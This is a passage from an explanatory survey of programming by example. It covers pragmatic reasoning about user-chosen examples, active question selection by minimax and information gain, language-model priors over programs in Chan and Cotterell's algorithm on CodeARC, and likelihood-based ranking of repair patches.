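To compare this cost with MaxSynth's, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs for each task and used each cost to select one. They found no significant difference on 30 standard tasks, or when they added noise. When they varied the number of training examples from 1 to 500, selecting with their cost gave more accurate programs at all eight sizes, with the largest gain, 6.8 points, for a single example. In a separate test with a proper search and only positive examples, an approximate version of their cost was 9.2 points more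 accurate on average. Unlike MaxSynth's, their cost relies on the assumption that every set of examples a rule allows is equally likely to be the one the user supplies.

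## Using the fact that a person chose the examples

People explaining a rule don't usually pick their examples at random. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) compares two ways to teach "even numbers": (2, 2, 2) and (2, 18, 202). If a teacher draws three even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, both sets are equally likely. But a learner who sees the first set would probably conclude that the concept is the number 2, so a helpful teacher would choose the second.

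A synthesizer can use this in the column of initials. After a user types "GBH" beside "Grace Brewster Hopper", R1 and R3 still fit. But a user who wanted R3, the first letter of every word, could have ruled out R1 by typing "LvB" beside "Ludwig van Beethoven". The choice of Hopper is therefore weak evidence for R1.

### The rational speech acts model

Linguists call this kind of reasoning pragmatic, because the listener considers what the speaker could have said instead. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed it as a calculation in 2012, in the rational speech acts (RSA) model. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with three cartoon faces: one bare, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. If someone says "glasses", the listener should pick the face with only glasses, because "hat"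 would have been a better description of the face with both.

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, applied the model to programming by example. The user is the speaker, the synthesizer is the listener, and examples take the place of words. If all programs have equal prior weight, the calculation for one example u and a program p has three steps:

1. The literal listener treats all programs that fit the example as equally likely: L₀(p | u) = 1 / (number of programs that fit u) if p fits u, and 0 otherwise.
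2. The speaker prefers examples that would lead the literal listener to the intended program: S(u | p) = L₀(p | u) / (sum of L₀(p | v) over all possible examples v).
3. The pragmatic listener works backward from the speaker: L₁(p | u) = S(u | p) / (sum of S(u | q) over all programs q).

Suppose R1, R2 and R3 are the only programs, and the user can send one example, about Lovelace, Hopper or Beethoven. The last three columns give the probability that the speaker sends each example, given the intended rule.

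| Example | Programs that fit | Wants R1 | Wants R2 | Wants R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace, AL | R1, R2, R3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Hopper, GBH | R1, R3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Hopper, GH | R2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Beethoven, LB | R1, R2 | 0.375 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Beethoven, LvB | R3 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

The first column of probabilities comes from L₀ values of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 4/3. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. For R3, the L₀ values are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The last value is 1 because "LvB" identifies R3 on its own.

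Given "GBH" for Hopper, the literal listener gives R1 and R3 a probability of 0.5 each. The pragmatic listener gives R1 a probability of 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.27), or about 0.58, and R3 the remaining 0.42.

When there are several examples, Pu and colleagues multiply the speaker's probabilities for each example, given the examples already sent. In their small illustration, a program is an unbroken segment on a strip of four cells, and the user marks the second and third cells as filled. Four segments contain both cells, so the literal listener assigns each a probability of 25 percent. The pragmatic listener assigns 31 percent to the segment of just those two cells.

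### Why the model still needs a prior

The same reasoning can favor a memorizing program. Suppose T, the lookup table for Lovelace and Turing, is also a candidate, and users only show inputs for which their intended program has an output. Of the three names, a user who wanted T could only show Lovelace, so they would send that example with probability 1, while a user who wanted R1 would send it with probability 0.2. Given "AL" for Lovelace, the pragmatic listener assigns T a probability of 67 percent.

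This is an extreme case of what psychologists call the size principle. If someone draws n examples at random from a concept with |h| members, the probability of any particular sequence is (1/|h|)^n, so a sequence is more probable under a smaller concept that contains all its examples. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers from 1 to 100, which include 7 powers of two and 50 even numbers. The single example 2 is 7 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers", and the examples 2, 16 and 4 are 364 times as probable.

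By this measure, two random examples favor a two-row table by a factor of 250,000, or about 18 bits, over a rule that covers a thousand names. But with full names as keys, T is 156 bits longer than R1, so a prior based on length outweighs that advantage. In the third step, a designer can include such a prior by multiplying S(u | p) by the prior weight of p. With the invented weights used earlier for these four programs, T's share falls from 67 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

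### What happened when people used it

Pu and colleagues tested the model with patterns of colored chickens, pigs and pebbles on a 7 × 7 grid. Their language can produce 17,976 different patterns, and an example is one symbol placed on one square. They recruited 55 people online and analyzed the results of the 48 who passed a quiz on the instructions. Each person had to get two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, to reproduce the same ten patterns. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess of the pattern.

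People needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (Pu and colleagues' regression implies averages of about 5.3 and 8.1). With the literal robot, people had to place pebbles around a pattern to show where it ended, whereas the pragmatic robot could infer the pattern's size from symbols in opposite corners.

Vaithilingam and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Each of their 30 participants had to convey four regular expressions, from 350 possible ones over the digits 0 and 1, to both kinds of synthesizer. Half the participants could give only positive examples, which are strings that match the pattern, while the other half could also give strings that don't match.

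| Examples allowed | Pragmatic: tasks completed | Literal: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 57 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Positive and negative | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

Negative examples made up for the lack of pragmatic reasoning, but participants found them harder to think of. Across both groups, the median number of examples per task was two with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the literal one.

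The literal synthesizer is a weak baseline in both studies because it picks at random among the programs that fit. Vaithilingam and colleagues couldn't have it pick the shortest program instead, because the shortest pattern in their language accepts every string of 0s and 1s and so fits any set of positive examples. In one comparison, Pu and colleagues tested the pragmatic listener against a hand-made prior that favored patterns with fewer symbols. When a simulated speaker chose the examples, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 examples on average, compared with 3.8 for the prior. The pragmatic listener had an advantage, though, because the simulated speaker chose examples exactly as that listener assumes. Neither study compared pragmatic reasoning with a ranking learned from solved tasks, like the rankings used for spreadsheets.

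### Replacing the calculation with one ranking

The exact calculation compares every program with every other on every possible example, so its computation time grows with the square of the number of programs. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, do the slow computation in advance. They simulate conversations between the speaker and the pragmatic listener, and record how the listener ranks the programs after each example. They then combine these records into a single ranking of all programs, which the synthesizer uses like any other ranking function.

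For a single example, they prove that such a ranking can match the exact method perfectly. With equal priors, this is because L₀(p | u) is the same for every program that fits u, so the order depends only on the sum in the second step, which doesn't involve the example the user sent. This sum is 4/3 for R1 and 11/6 for R2 and R3. After any single example that fits both R1 and one of the other two, R1 therefore leads that program by 11 to 8. The model ranks programs higher when they are hard to single out with one example, and an ordinary prior can do the same.

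With several examples, the exact method can rank p above q after one set and below it after another, which no fixed ranking can reproduce. To see how much this matters, the 2024 study replayed the examples people gave in the two earlier experiments. It built the ranking in two ways, by repeatedly swapping pairs of programs in a list and by training a neural network to score programs. The table shows the percentage of target programs found.

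| Task, and the synthesizer people had used | Literal | Exact pragmatic | Swapped list | Neural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, literal | 64 | 75 | 72 | 78 |
| Grid patterns, pragmatic | 15 | 92 | 50 | 87 |
| Regular expressions, literal | 28 | 88 | 82 | 35 |
| Regular expressions, pragmatic | 13 | 82 | 68 | 28 |

The better ranking came close to the exact method in most rows and was over a hundred times faster. The neural score was better for grid patterns and the swapped list for regular expressions, probably because 350 programs are too few to train a network on. The second and fourth rows also put the other synthesizers at a disadvantage, since people stopped adding examples once the pragmatic one had guessed correctly.

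In a live test, eight people each tried to convey four regular expressions from a set of 3,500, which is too large for the exact method to respond in time. They succeeded in 94 percent of attempts with the swapped list and in 66 percent with the literal synthesizer.

### Training on informative examples

Listing every program is impossible in a realistic language, so *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) uses the RSA model only to produce training data. It starts with two neural networks trained on random examples. One writes regular expressions from examples, and the other generates examples for a given expression. For each target expression, the second network generates candidate examples and the first generates other expressions that might fit them. The RSA calculation on this small sample picks the example that best singles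 out the target. Both networks then train on the chosen examples, and the process repeats.

Eleven people tested the resulting synthesizer, PRAX, and two other systems on a total of 340 regular expressions, divided among the three, with up to ten examples for each expression. They succeeded with 66 percent of the expressions they gave to PRAX and 43 percent of those they gave to the network trained on random examples. A third network, also trained on examples that people had written for 400 expressions, reached 59 percent. The difference between 59 and 66 percent is within the margin of error, so the generated examples were about as useful as the human ones.

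In one case, PRAX avoided an overfit program. The user gave strings such as "Aiii", "Bii" and "BBiiii" to convey a pattern of capital letters followed by two to four i's. The network trained on random examples returned a pattern that allowed only As or only Bs before the i's, while PRAX allowed any capitals.

*Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to code that language models write from English instructions. The method generates alternative instructions from the candidate programs and favors the candidates that the original instruction supports most distinctively. It had the best average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

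### Language models and chosen examples

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether language models draw such inferences without special training. They told five models, including GPT-4o, that a computer program had produced certain numbers, and asked whether it would also produce another. As people see more examples, they increasingly favor the smallest concept that fits. The models mostly didn't, and Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as "even" or "a power of 2", GPT-4o's answers closely resembled people's.

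The reasoning model o1-mini made the opposite mistake. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) found that after seeing one number, o1-mini rarely accepted any other. Its answers best matched a calculation that ignores priors and picks the concept that makes the examples most likely. For a single number, that is the concept containing only that number, so o1-mini's error is the same as choosing T after one example. With four examples, its answers were about as close as people's to a calculation that includes a prior.

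These models are old, but newer ones still differ from people on related tasks. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments, some on concept learning. On the text experiments, the best model's average R² with human answers was 0.59, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human data. A model's repeated answers also varied little. The average R² covers many kinds of judgment, so it doesn't measure how well current models interpret a user's choice of examples.

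### When the user didn't choose to teach

The benefit depends on how carefully the user chooses. *Showing versus Doing* gives a formula for the teacher in which an exponent α represents this care:

S(u | p) = L(p | u)^α / (sum of L(p | v)^α over all possible examples v).

At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher becomes certain to pick a best example. With the literal listener as L, the probability of R1 after "GBH" for Hopper changes as follows:

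| α | Probability of R1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| no limit | 1.00 |

A synthesizer can overrule a good prior if it assumes the user chose the examples more carefully than they did. If R3 has twice the prior weight of R1, R3 stays ahead at α = 1, but R1 overtakes it at α = 2. A user who wanted R3 and just happened to pick Hopper would then get the wrong rule.

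In Pu and colleagues' experiment, people using the pragmatic robot were about as efficient as the simulated speaker. But they could place any symbol anywhere, and they knew that their task was to communicate a pattern. *FlashProfile* (2017) notes that spreadsheet users, by contrast, typically fill in only the first few rows. If Beethoven is in row 400, a user who starts at the top hasn't chosen to leave him out, so α is effectively zero.

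Other users show only typical cases. Someone who wants R3 may type "AL" for Lovelace because hers is an ordinary name. With only the three rules as candidates, the pragmatic listener assigns R1 a probability of 41 percent and the other two 30 percent each, although the user would have shown Lovelace whichever rule they wanted. Even in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study, four participants listed as many positive examples as they could without looking at the synthesizer's guesses. Some examples are wrong, and a single wrong output gives the intended program a probability of zero. *Example-Driven User Intent Discovery* (2020) mentions an online study that identified seven types of mistakes people commonly make with these systems.

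Test suites are another poor fit. A programmer testing a function that extracts initials might include an empty cell and a name with two spaces in a row, because code often fails on such inputs. These tests rule out faulty versions of the intended rule. But the programmer may never have thought about other reasonable rules, so a suite without a name like Beethoven's is little evidence against R3.

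A synthesizer also can't apply both pragmatic reasoning and the Occam bound to the same examples, because the bound requires them to be random. If the names are random, their selection gives no evidence about which of the three rules the user wants, so the pragmatic listener should behave like the literal one.

A synthesizer that picks the inputs itself does not have to guess how the user chose examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes such a system. The user supplies only the outputs, and the system rules out the programs that disagree with them.

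## Asking for further examples

R1, R2 and R3 all fit "Ada Lovelace" and "Alan Turing". A synthesizer can run the three rules on the other names, find one for which their outputs differ, and ask the user for that name's initials, instead of waiting for the user to notice a mistake.

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues built a synthesizer on this idea in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010). A constraint solver looks for two programs that fit all the examples so far and a distinguishing input, on which their outputs differ. The synthesizer asks an oracle for the correct output, adds the answer to the examples and repeats. Any answer rules out at least one of the two programs. If no distinguishing input exists, all the consistent programs behave identically, so the synthesizer can return any of them. They applied the method to deobfuscation, which means working out what deliberately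 obscured code does. The obscured program can serve as the oracle, because the synthesizer can run it on new inputs.

One chosen input can replace many random ones. In the column of a thousand names, three of which have middle parts, it takes about a thousand random examples to reduce the chance that R2 fits them all to 5 percent. But a synthesizer that has both R1 and R2 can run them on every row, without asking the user, and find the three rows where they differ. The user's answer for one of those rows then shows which rule is wrong.

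### Minimax and entropy

Most columns contain several distinguishing inputs, and some are more useful than others. The table assumes that the three rules have equal weight.

| Name | R1 | R2 | R3 | Most rules that can remain | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon | CS | CS | CS | 3 | 0 bits |
| Grace Brewster Hopper | GBH | GH | GBH | 2 | 0.92 bits |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | LB | LB | LvB | 2 | 0.92 bits |
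| Maria de la Cruz Lopez | MCL | ML | MdlCL | 1 | 1.58 bits |

Asking about Lopez always identifies the rule. Asking about Hopper identifies it only if the answer is "GH"; otherwise, the synthesizer needs a second question to distinguish R1 from R3.

The last two columns correspond to two selection rules. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) uses minimax. For each input, this rule finds the least helpful answer, which is the one that would leave the most weight on the surviving programs, and then picks the input for which that weight is smallest. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead picks the input whose output has the highest entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Eusolver uses to choose conditions. The probability of an output is the total weight of the programs that produce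 it. For Hopper, "GBH" has probability 2/3 and "GH" has 1/3, so the entropy is 0.92 bits.

A third rule, expected information gain, measures how much an answer reduces the uncertainty about the program. Three equally likely rules have an entropy of 1.58 bits. After asking about Hopper, there is a 2/3 chance that two rules remain (1 bit) and a 1/3 chance that one remains (0 bits), for an average of 0.67 bits. The gain is 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits after rounding, the same as the entropy of the output. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the two quantities are always equal if each program gives a definite output for every input, so choosing by output entropy is the same as choosing by information gain.

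Minimax and entropy can select different inputs. Suppose 20 equally likely programs remain. One input divides them into two groups of 10, and another divides them into groups of 11, 3, 3 and 3. Minimax selects the first input because it leaves at most 10 programs, while the second could leave 11. Entropy selects the second because its expected information is 1.71 bits, against 1.00 for the first. The second input also leaves fewer programs on average, 7.4 instead of 10.

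Unequal weights can also change which example to ask for. With the earlier invented weights, 4 to 3 to 2 for R1, R2 and R3, Hopper still yields 0.92 bits but Beethoven yields only 0.76.

All three rules look just one question ahead. Both papers show that finding the plan that needs the fewest questions overall is NP-hard. Ji and colleagues cite a guarantee that minimax needs at most a multiple of the best possible average number of questions, where the multiple depends only on the logarithm of the number of programs.

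### Finding a good question quickly

The best question is too hard to calculate exactly, even when looking only one question ahead. Ji and colleagues give a language with nine different programs, such as "if x ≤ y then x else y". Asking about the input x = −1, y = 1 rules out at least five of them, whatever the answer. But two 32-bit numbers allow 2^64 questions, and real languages have far more than nine programs.

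Their system, SampleSy, therefore draws a random sample of the consistent programs and has a constraint solver find the best minimax question for that sample. It draws more programs while the user thinks. A sample of 20 worked almost as well as one of 5,000. A variant called EpsSy accepts a small risk of error to ask fewer questions. It takes a program recommended by another synthesizer and asks the user about inputs on which many of the sampled programs disagree with it. A wrong recommendation has roughly an even chance of failing each such test, so EpsSy returns the recommended program once it passes five. It also stops if nearly all the sampled programs behave identically.

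The comparison used a simulated user who always answered correctly. The table shows the average number of questions.

| Tasks | Random distinguishing input | SampleSy | EpsSy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair (16) | 13.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| String editing (150) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6 percent of runs. For string editing, a random distinguishing input was nearly as good as a carefully chosen one, probably because those tasks needed few questions anyway. Careful choice helped more on harder tasks.

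Tiwari and colleagues counted two kinds of failure on 791 string tasks. The system asks a needless question when the current program already gives the correct answer. It misses a question when it stops with a wrong program, so the user has to find a row the program gets wrong. The baseline asks no questions, so the user has to find every error.

| Method | Solved within one round | Solved within four rounds | Needless questions | Missed questions |
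|---|---|---|---|---|
| User finds the errors | 11 | 184 | 0 | 4,840 |
| Entropy, no grouping | 11 | 184 | 5,082 | 3 |
| Entropy, rows grouped by output | 409 | 717 | 276 | 193 |
| Entropy, rows grouped by input and output | 296 | 655 | 783 | 139 |

Using entropy alone shifted the work of finding errors from the user to the system but didn't reduce the number of rounds. Grouping rows that look alike and considering only a few from each group did reduce it, because the system stopped sooner, but stopping sooner also means missing more errors. Tiwari and colleagues generally consider a missed question worse than a needless one, because the user then has to find the next bad row by hand, while a needless question only requires confirming an output. They add that needless questions can irritate users and make them distrust the system, and that after a missed question users may stop too early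 and keep a wrong program.

The best selection rule may depend on the kind of program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) studied programs that contain neural networks, and compared a worst-case rule like minimax with an average-case rule and with choosing questions at random. The worst-case rule gave the best balance between the number of rounds and computing time. This was somewhat surprising because the average-case rule also used the networks' prediction probabilities.

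### Whether people notice wrong outputs

A system that asks no questions relies on people to spot its mistakes. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this. Their 29 participants extracted data from three text files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. The files contained traps; in the log, for example, the obvious way to extract the data missed one of the five experiments.

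Each participant used a different interface for each file. The basic one highlighted what the program had extracted. Another also described the program in English and offered alternatives for each part. A third displayed questions, such as whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The system generated these questions by comparing the top-ranked program with up to ten alternatives and finding the first place where their results differed.

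Mayer and colleagues checked 31 values where they expected mistakes, without telling participants about any errors. Participants left significantly fewer errors when the system asked questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and took about the same time. The English descriptions also helped, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). When each feature was available, 93 percent of participants used the questions and 45 percent opened the description. They rated the usefulness of the questions 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that of the descriptions 4.2.

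Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their results were right, so a user can feel sure of a column that still has wrong rows in it. People who left more errors tended to be less confident, but the correlation was only −0.25 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

The sample was small, and most participants had programming experience. More than 50 others quit before finishing the last task, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

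### Questions for programs written by a language model

These systems search small languages. Chan and Cotterell use the same approach for Python, with a language model supplying the candidate programs. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 test inputs similar to those in the starting examples.
2. The model under study writes 64 programs intended to fit the examples. The algorithm discards those that don't.
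3. The algorithm groups programs that give the same outputs on all 64 test inputs and adds up the weights in each group.
4. If one group has more than half the total weight, the algorithm returns a program from it. Otherwise, it picks the test input with the highest expected information gain, asks the oracle for the output and discards the programs that disagree.
5. If too few programs remain, the model writes 64 new ones, this time with the oracle's answers in the prompt. The algorithm then returns to step 3.

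A program's prior is the probability the model assigns to its code given only the starting examples. Later prompts make some programs more likely to appear in the sample. To correct for this, the algorithm divides each program's prior by its probability under the prompt that produced it.

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Let P be the starting weight of the group that contains the target program, with P at most 1/2. Suppose every answer carries at least γ bits, meaning that even the most likely answer to each question has a probability of at most 2^(−γ). With exact weights, the number of questions is at most

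⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2P))⌋ + 1.

Each correct answer keeps the target and multiplies its share of the weight by at least 2^γ. The algorithm stops by the time that share exceeds one half. For the three rules for initials, P is 1/3. If the first question is about Hopper, γ is 0.58 and the limit is two questions. If it is about Lopez, γ is 1.58 and the limit is one. If P is 1/1,000, the limit is 9 questions at one bit each or 18 at half a bit each.

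This theorem bounds how long the algorithm runs, but the algorithm can still return the wrong program. This happens exactly when the user's answers fail to rule out a group with a larger prior weight than the target's. For instance, if the prior gave R1 a weight of 60 percent, the algorithm would return R1 without asking any questions, even if the user wanted R3.

When the algorithm does find the right group, the Occam bound limits the program's error, where N is the number of test inputs, 64. The oracle has to answer only the few inputs that the algorithm asks about. But the bound is weak with only 64 inputs, since for a program with a prior of 2^(−60), it limits the error to 70 percent at 95 percent confidence.

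### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. The functions come from existing collections of programming exercises, mostly APPS, which includes competition-style problems. A model is given some input-output pairs from a hidden function and can request outputs for inputs of its choice, up to a total of 30 pairs. It can also submit two trial programs to a checker that looks for inputs on which they are wrong. The checker can miss errors, because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

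OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested. It solved 52.7 percent of the tasks when the functions had no meaningful names and 59.5 percent when they had names such as "is_palindrome". Like a good prior, a meaningful name makes some programs more plausible before the model receives any examples. These scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the much stronger models available in late 2026.

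Chan and Cotterell compared their algorithm with the benchmark's standard agent, in which the model itself decides what to ask and when to stop. They used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The function names were hidden. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | One starting example: agent | One starting example: algorithm | Ten starting examples: agent | Ten starting examples: algorithm |
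|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

The algorithm did better than the agent with five of the six models, although only the agent could use the checker before its final answer. Olmo3-7B gained the most, going from 11.3 to 33.2 percent with ten starting examples. Ministral-8B did worse with the algorithm in both settings. In 40 percent of its runs with one starting example, none of the programs it wrote fit the oracle's answers.

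Part of the gain comes from writing many programs, even without asking questions. With Olmo3-7B and one starting example, returning a program from the group with the most weight in the first sample solved 15.9 percent of tasks, which accounts for about half of that model's improvement over the agent. With Qwen2.5-32B, the same method solved 21.7 percent, less than the agent's 25.0, so its gain depended on the questions. In another control, the model wrote 112 programs, about as many as the full algorithm uses, and asked no questions. The full algorithm was significantly more accurate than this control for five of the six models.

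The method of choosing questions mattered much less. Choosing them by information gain saved about one example per run compared with choosing them at random, and accuracy differed by at most six percentage points among the four methods tested. In a smaller test on 100 problems, which weighted all consistent programs equally, neither minimax nor information gain consistently needed fewer examples.

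### A prior that is confident in the wrong program

The algorithm's main weakness is that it stops too early. Runs that started with one example and returned a program used an average of only 2.3 to 2.7 examples in total, so they typically stopped after one or two questions. Few runs reached the limit of 30.

If the weights were accurate, a group with more than half the weight would be the right one more than half the time. Chan and Cotterell found that, for every model, the group with the most prior weight was right far less often than its weight implied. The final results with one starting example show the same problem:

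| Model | No program fit the answers | Returned a wrong program | Returned a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 38% | 40% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 52% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 36% | 33% |
| Olmo3-7B | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| Ministral-8B | 40% | 42% | 17% |

When the algorithm settled on a program, the program was correct from 28 percent of the time with Olmo3-7B to 48 percent with Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the errors occurred because a program can match the target on all 64 test inputs and still fail the final check. The hidden functions may also be less natural than the programs people usually want, so the prior could be more accurate for ordinary users.

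Accuracy improves with more candidate programs. In a test with three of the models, it was still rising at 256 programs per sample, the largest number tried. With a larger set of test inputs, the algorithm settled on the target's group less often, but when it did, the program it returned was more often correct.

Stronger models might write better candidates and have better priors, but these experiments don't test that. The algorithm needs the probabilities a model assigns to a program under two different prompts, and companies that sell access to closed models may not provide them.

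### Where questions stop helping

One new name is enough to refute T, or even a table with a thousand rows, because a table has no output for names outside it. But if the inputs are unlimited, no finite number of answers can prove a general rule, because an exception could remain for a name that nobody has asked about. For example, the version of R1 that prints "ZZ" for Grace Brewster Hopper agrees with R1 on every other name, so only a question about Hopper can tell the two apart.

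Also, a synthesizer can only ask about disagreements among the programs it has. If its language contains R2 but neither R1 nor R3, it may find no disagreement and return R2 without asking a question. A language model that writes 64 versions of the same mistake causes the same problem.

Wrong answers are harder to recover from than missing ones. If a user who wants R1 absentmindedly types "GH" for Hopper, a synthesizer that treats every answer as correct eliminates R1 permanently. Ji and colleagues left such mistakes out of their simulation, in which SampleSy needed as many as 18 questions for a single task. People are more likely to make a mistake or give up during a session that long.

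Some tasks have no oracle. A programmer with a fixed set of tests and no working version of the function has to calculate each new output by hand, and a researcher fitting a rule to old measurements may be unable to take new ones. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* used a language model's predictions in place of a person's answers, but in its task with random letters, a wrong prediction eliminated the intended rule.

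## Using a language model's probabilities as a prior over programs

When nobody can answer further questions, a synthesizer has only its prior for choosing among the programs that fit the examples. A language model trained on code can serve as that prior. It assigns a probability to any program, so nobody has to choose features or write a grammar. Chan and Cotterell found such priors overconfident, but the priors contain a lot of information about the programs people usually write.

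### From probabilities to bits

A code model treats a program as a sequence of tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a program p with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product

P(p) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

If a language model assigns probability P(p) to a program p, the program's description length is −log₂ P(p), so each token adds −log₂ of its probability. A token with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 adds about ten. If the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1, some prefix-free code gives every program this length, rounded up to a whole bit. The Occam bound then holds with P(p) as the weight, as long as neither the model's training data nor its prompt contains the examples.

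Counting tokens, by contrast, gives each one the same weight. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, showed that the code people write is much more predictable than this implies. After "for(i=0;i<10", most programmers can guess the next several tokens, so those tokens should count for very little. Hindle and colleagues trained n-gram models, which predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, on ten Java projects and on English text. English took about 10 bits per token with no context and just under 8 with long contexts. Java took far fewer, under 2 bits in some cases. If all the distinct tokens in a project were equally likely, each would take 13 to 17 bits.

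Java's simple syntax explains only part of this. A model trained on one project predicted unseen code from that project better than code from any of the other nine. A code model's prior therefore depends on the code it was trained on, and a correct program in an unfamiliar style can get a low probability.

### Copying from the prompt

The main difficulty arises when the prompt contains the examples, because a lookup table then consists mostly of text already in the prompt. Language models are good at copying, so they can give the table a high probability. This effect predates current models. *On the “naturalness” of buggy code* (2016) describes cache language models, which raise the probability of token sequences that have already appeared nearby.

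Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting a lookup table takes 8 bits. Each row takes 26 bits if the model has to generate the name and the initials, but only 2 bits if it can copy them from the prompt.

| Program | Bits, examples not in the prompt | Bits, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25 | 15 |
| T with two rows | 60 | 12 |
| Table with ten rows | 268 | 28 |

With two examples in the prompt, the table T is shorter than R1. With ten, R1 is shorter again, but only because copying a row still takes 2 bits. A model that has copied several rows may be almost certain of the next one. If each row took a tenth of a bit, T would stay shorter than R1 for up to 69 rows.

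Examples shouldn't change the ranking of consistent programs in this way. If the inputs were chosen without regard to the program, exact updating keeps the relative probabilities of consistent programs the same, so two examples should make R1 and T shorter by the same number of bits. In the table above, R1 gets 10 bits shorter and T gets 48 bits shorter, so T gains 38 bits on R1 just from copying.

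A synthesizer can avoid this by leaving the examples out of the prompt when it scores a program. The prompt can still include a task description or the function's name, as long as neither contains the answers. Chan and Cotterell's prior includes the starting examples, so their algorithm has to rely on its test inputs and questions to expose a table.

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, compared the two scores to learn what makes a task hard for a model trained to write programs from examples. They measured how much computation each task took and compared it with the program's size, its description length without the examples, and its description length with them. The last was the best predictor, so the model was using the examples rather than guessing typical programs and checking them. But this result is about search time, and a score that predicts which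 programs a model will find quickly may also favor lookup tables that it can quickly copy from the examples.

### Ranking patches that pass the tests

Program repair provides the most evidence on whether likelihood can identify overfitting. A repair tool changes a faulty program until it passes a test suite, and many of its patches fit only the tests. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites earlier studies that found overfitting in 73 to 81 percent of patches on two benchmarks and in 92 to 98 percent of patches from three repair techniques.

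*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) asked whether improbable code is more likely to be faulty, and suggested using a language model to guide the search for repairs. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) tested the idea with nine models. It scored each patch by its negative log probability, which this literature calls entropy, either summed or averaged over its tokens. When OpenAI's Codex wrote single-line patches for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the average score per token was 0.19 for correct patches, 0.28 for plausible ones (those that pass the tests) and 0.57 for patches that failed the tests. The gap between correct and plausible patches was usually small, and when Codex filled in missing code using the text on both sides, both averaged 0.43.

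The sum ranked patches slightly better than the average, probably because it also favors short patches. *Attention* (2022) found the same small advantage on other data, and both scores beat three methods based on features of the code. The choice between sum and average would matter more for lookup tables. With the invented numbers above, if R1 has 15 tokens and the ten-row table has 100, R1 averages 1 bit per token and the table 0.28. The average therefore ranks the table first, although the table's sum, which is its description length, is almost twice R1's.

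In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) scored each patch by how much it lowered entropy relative to the code it replaced. In one example, the bug was a missing check for an empty value. The correct patch scored 0.25, while a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug scored −1.18. A third patch failed the tests but scored −0.39, higher than the second, so the score did not predict test results in this case.

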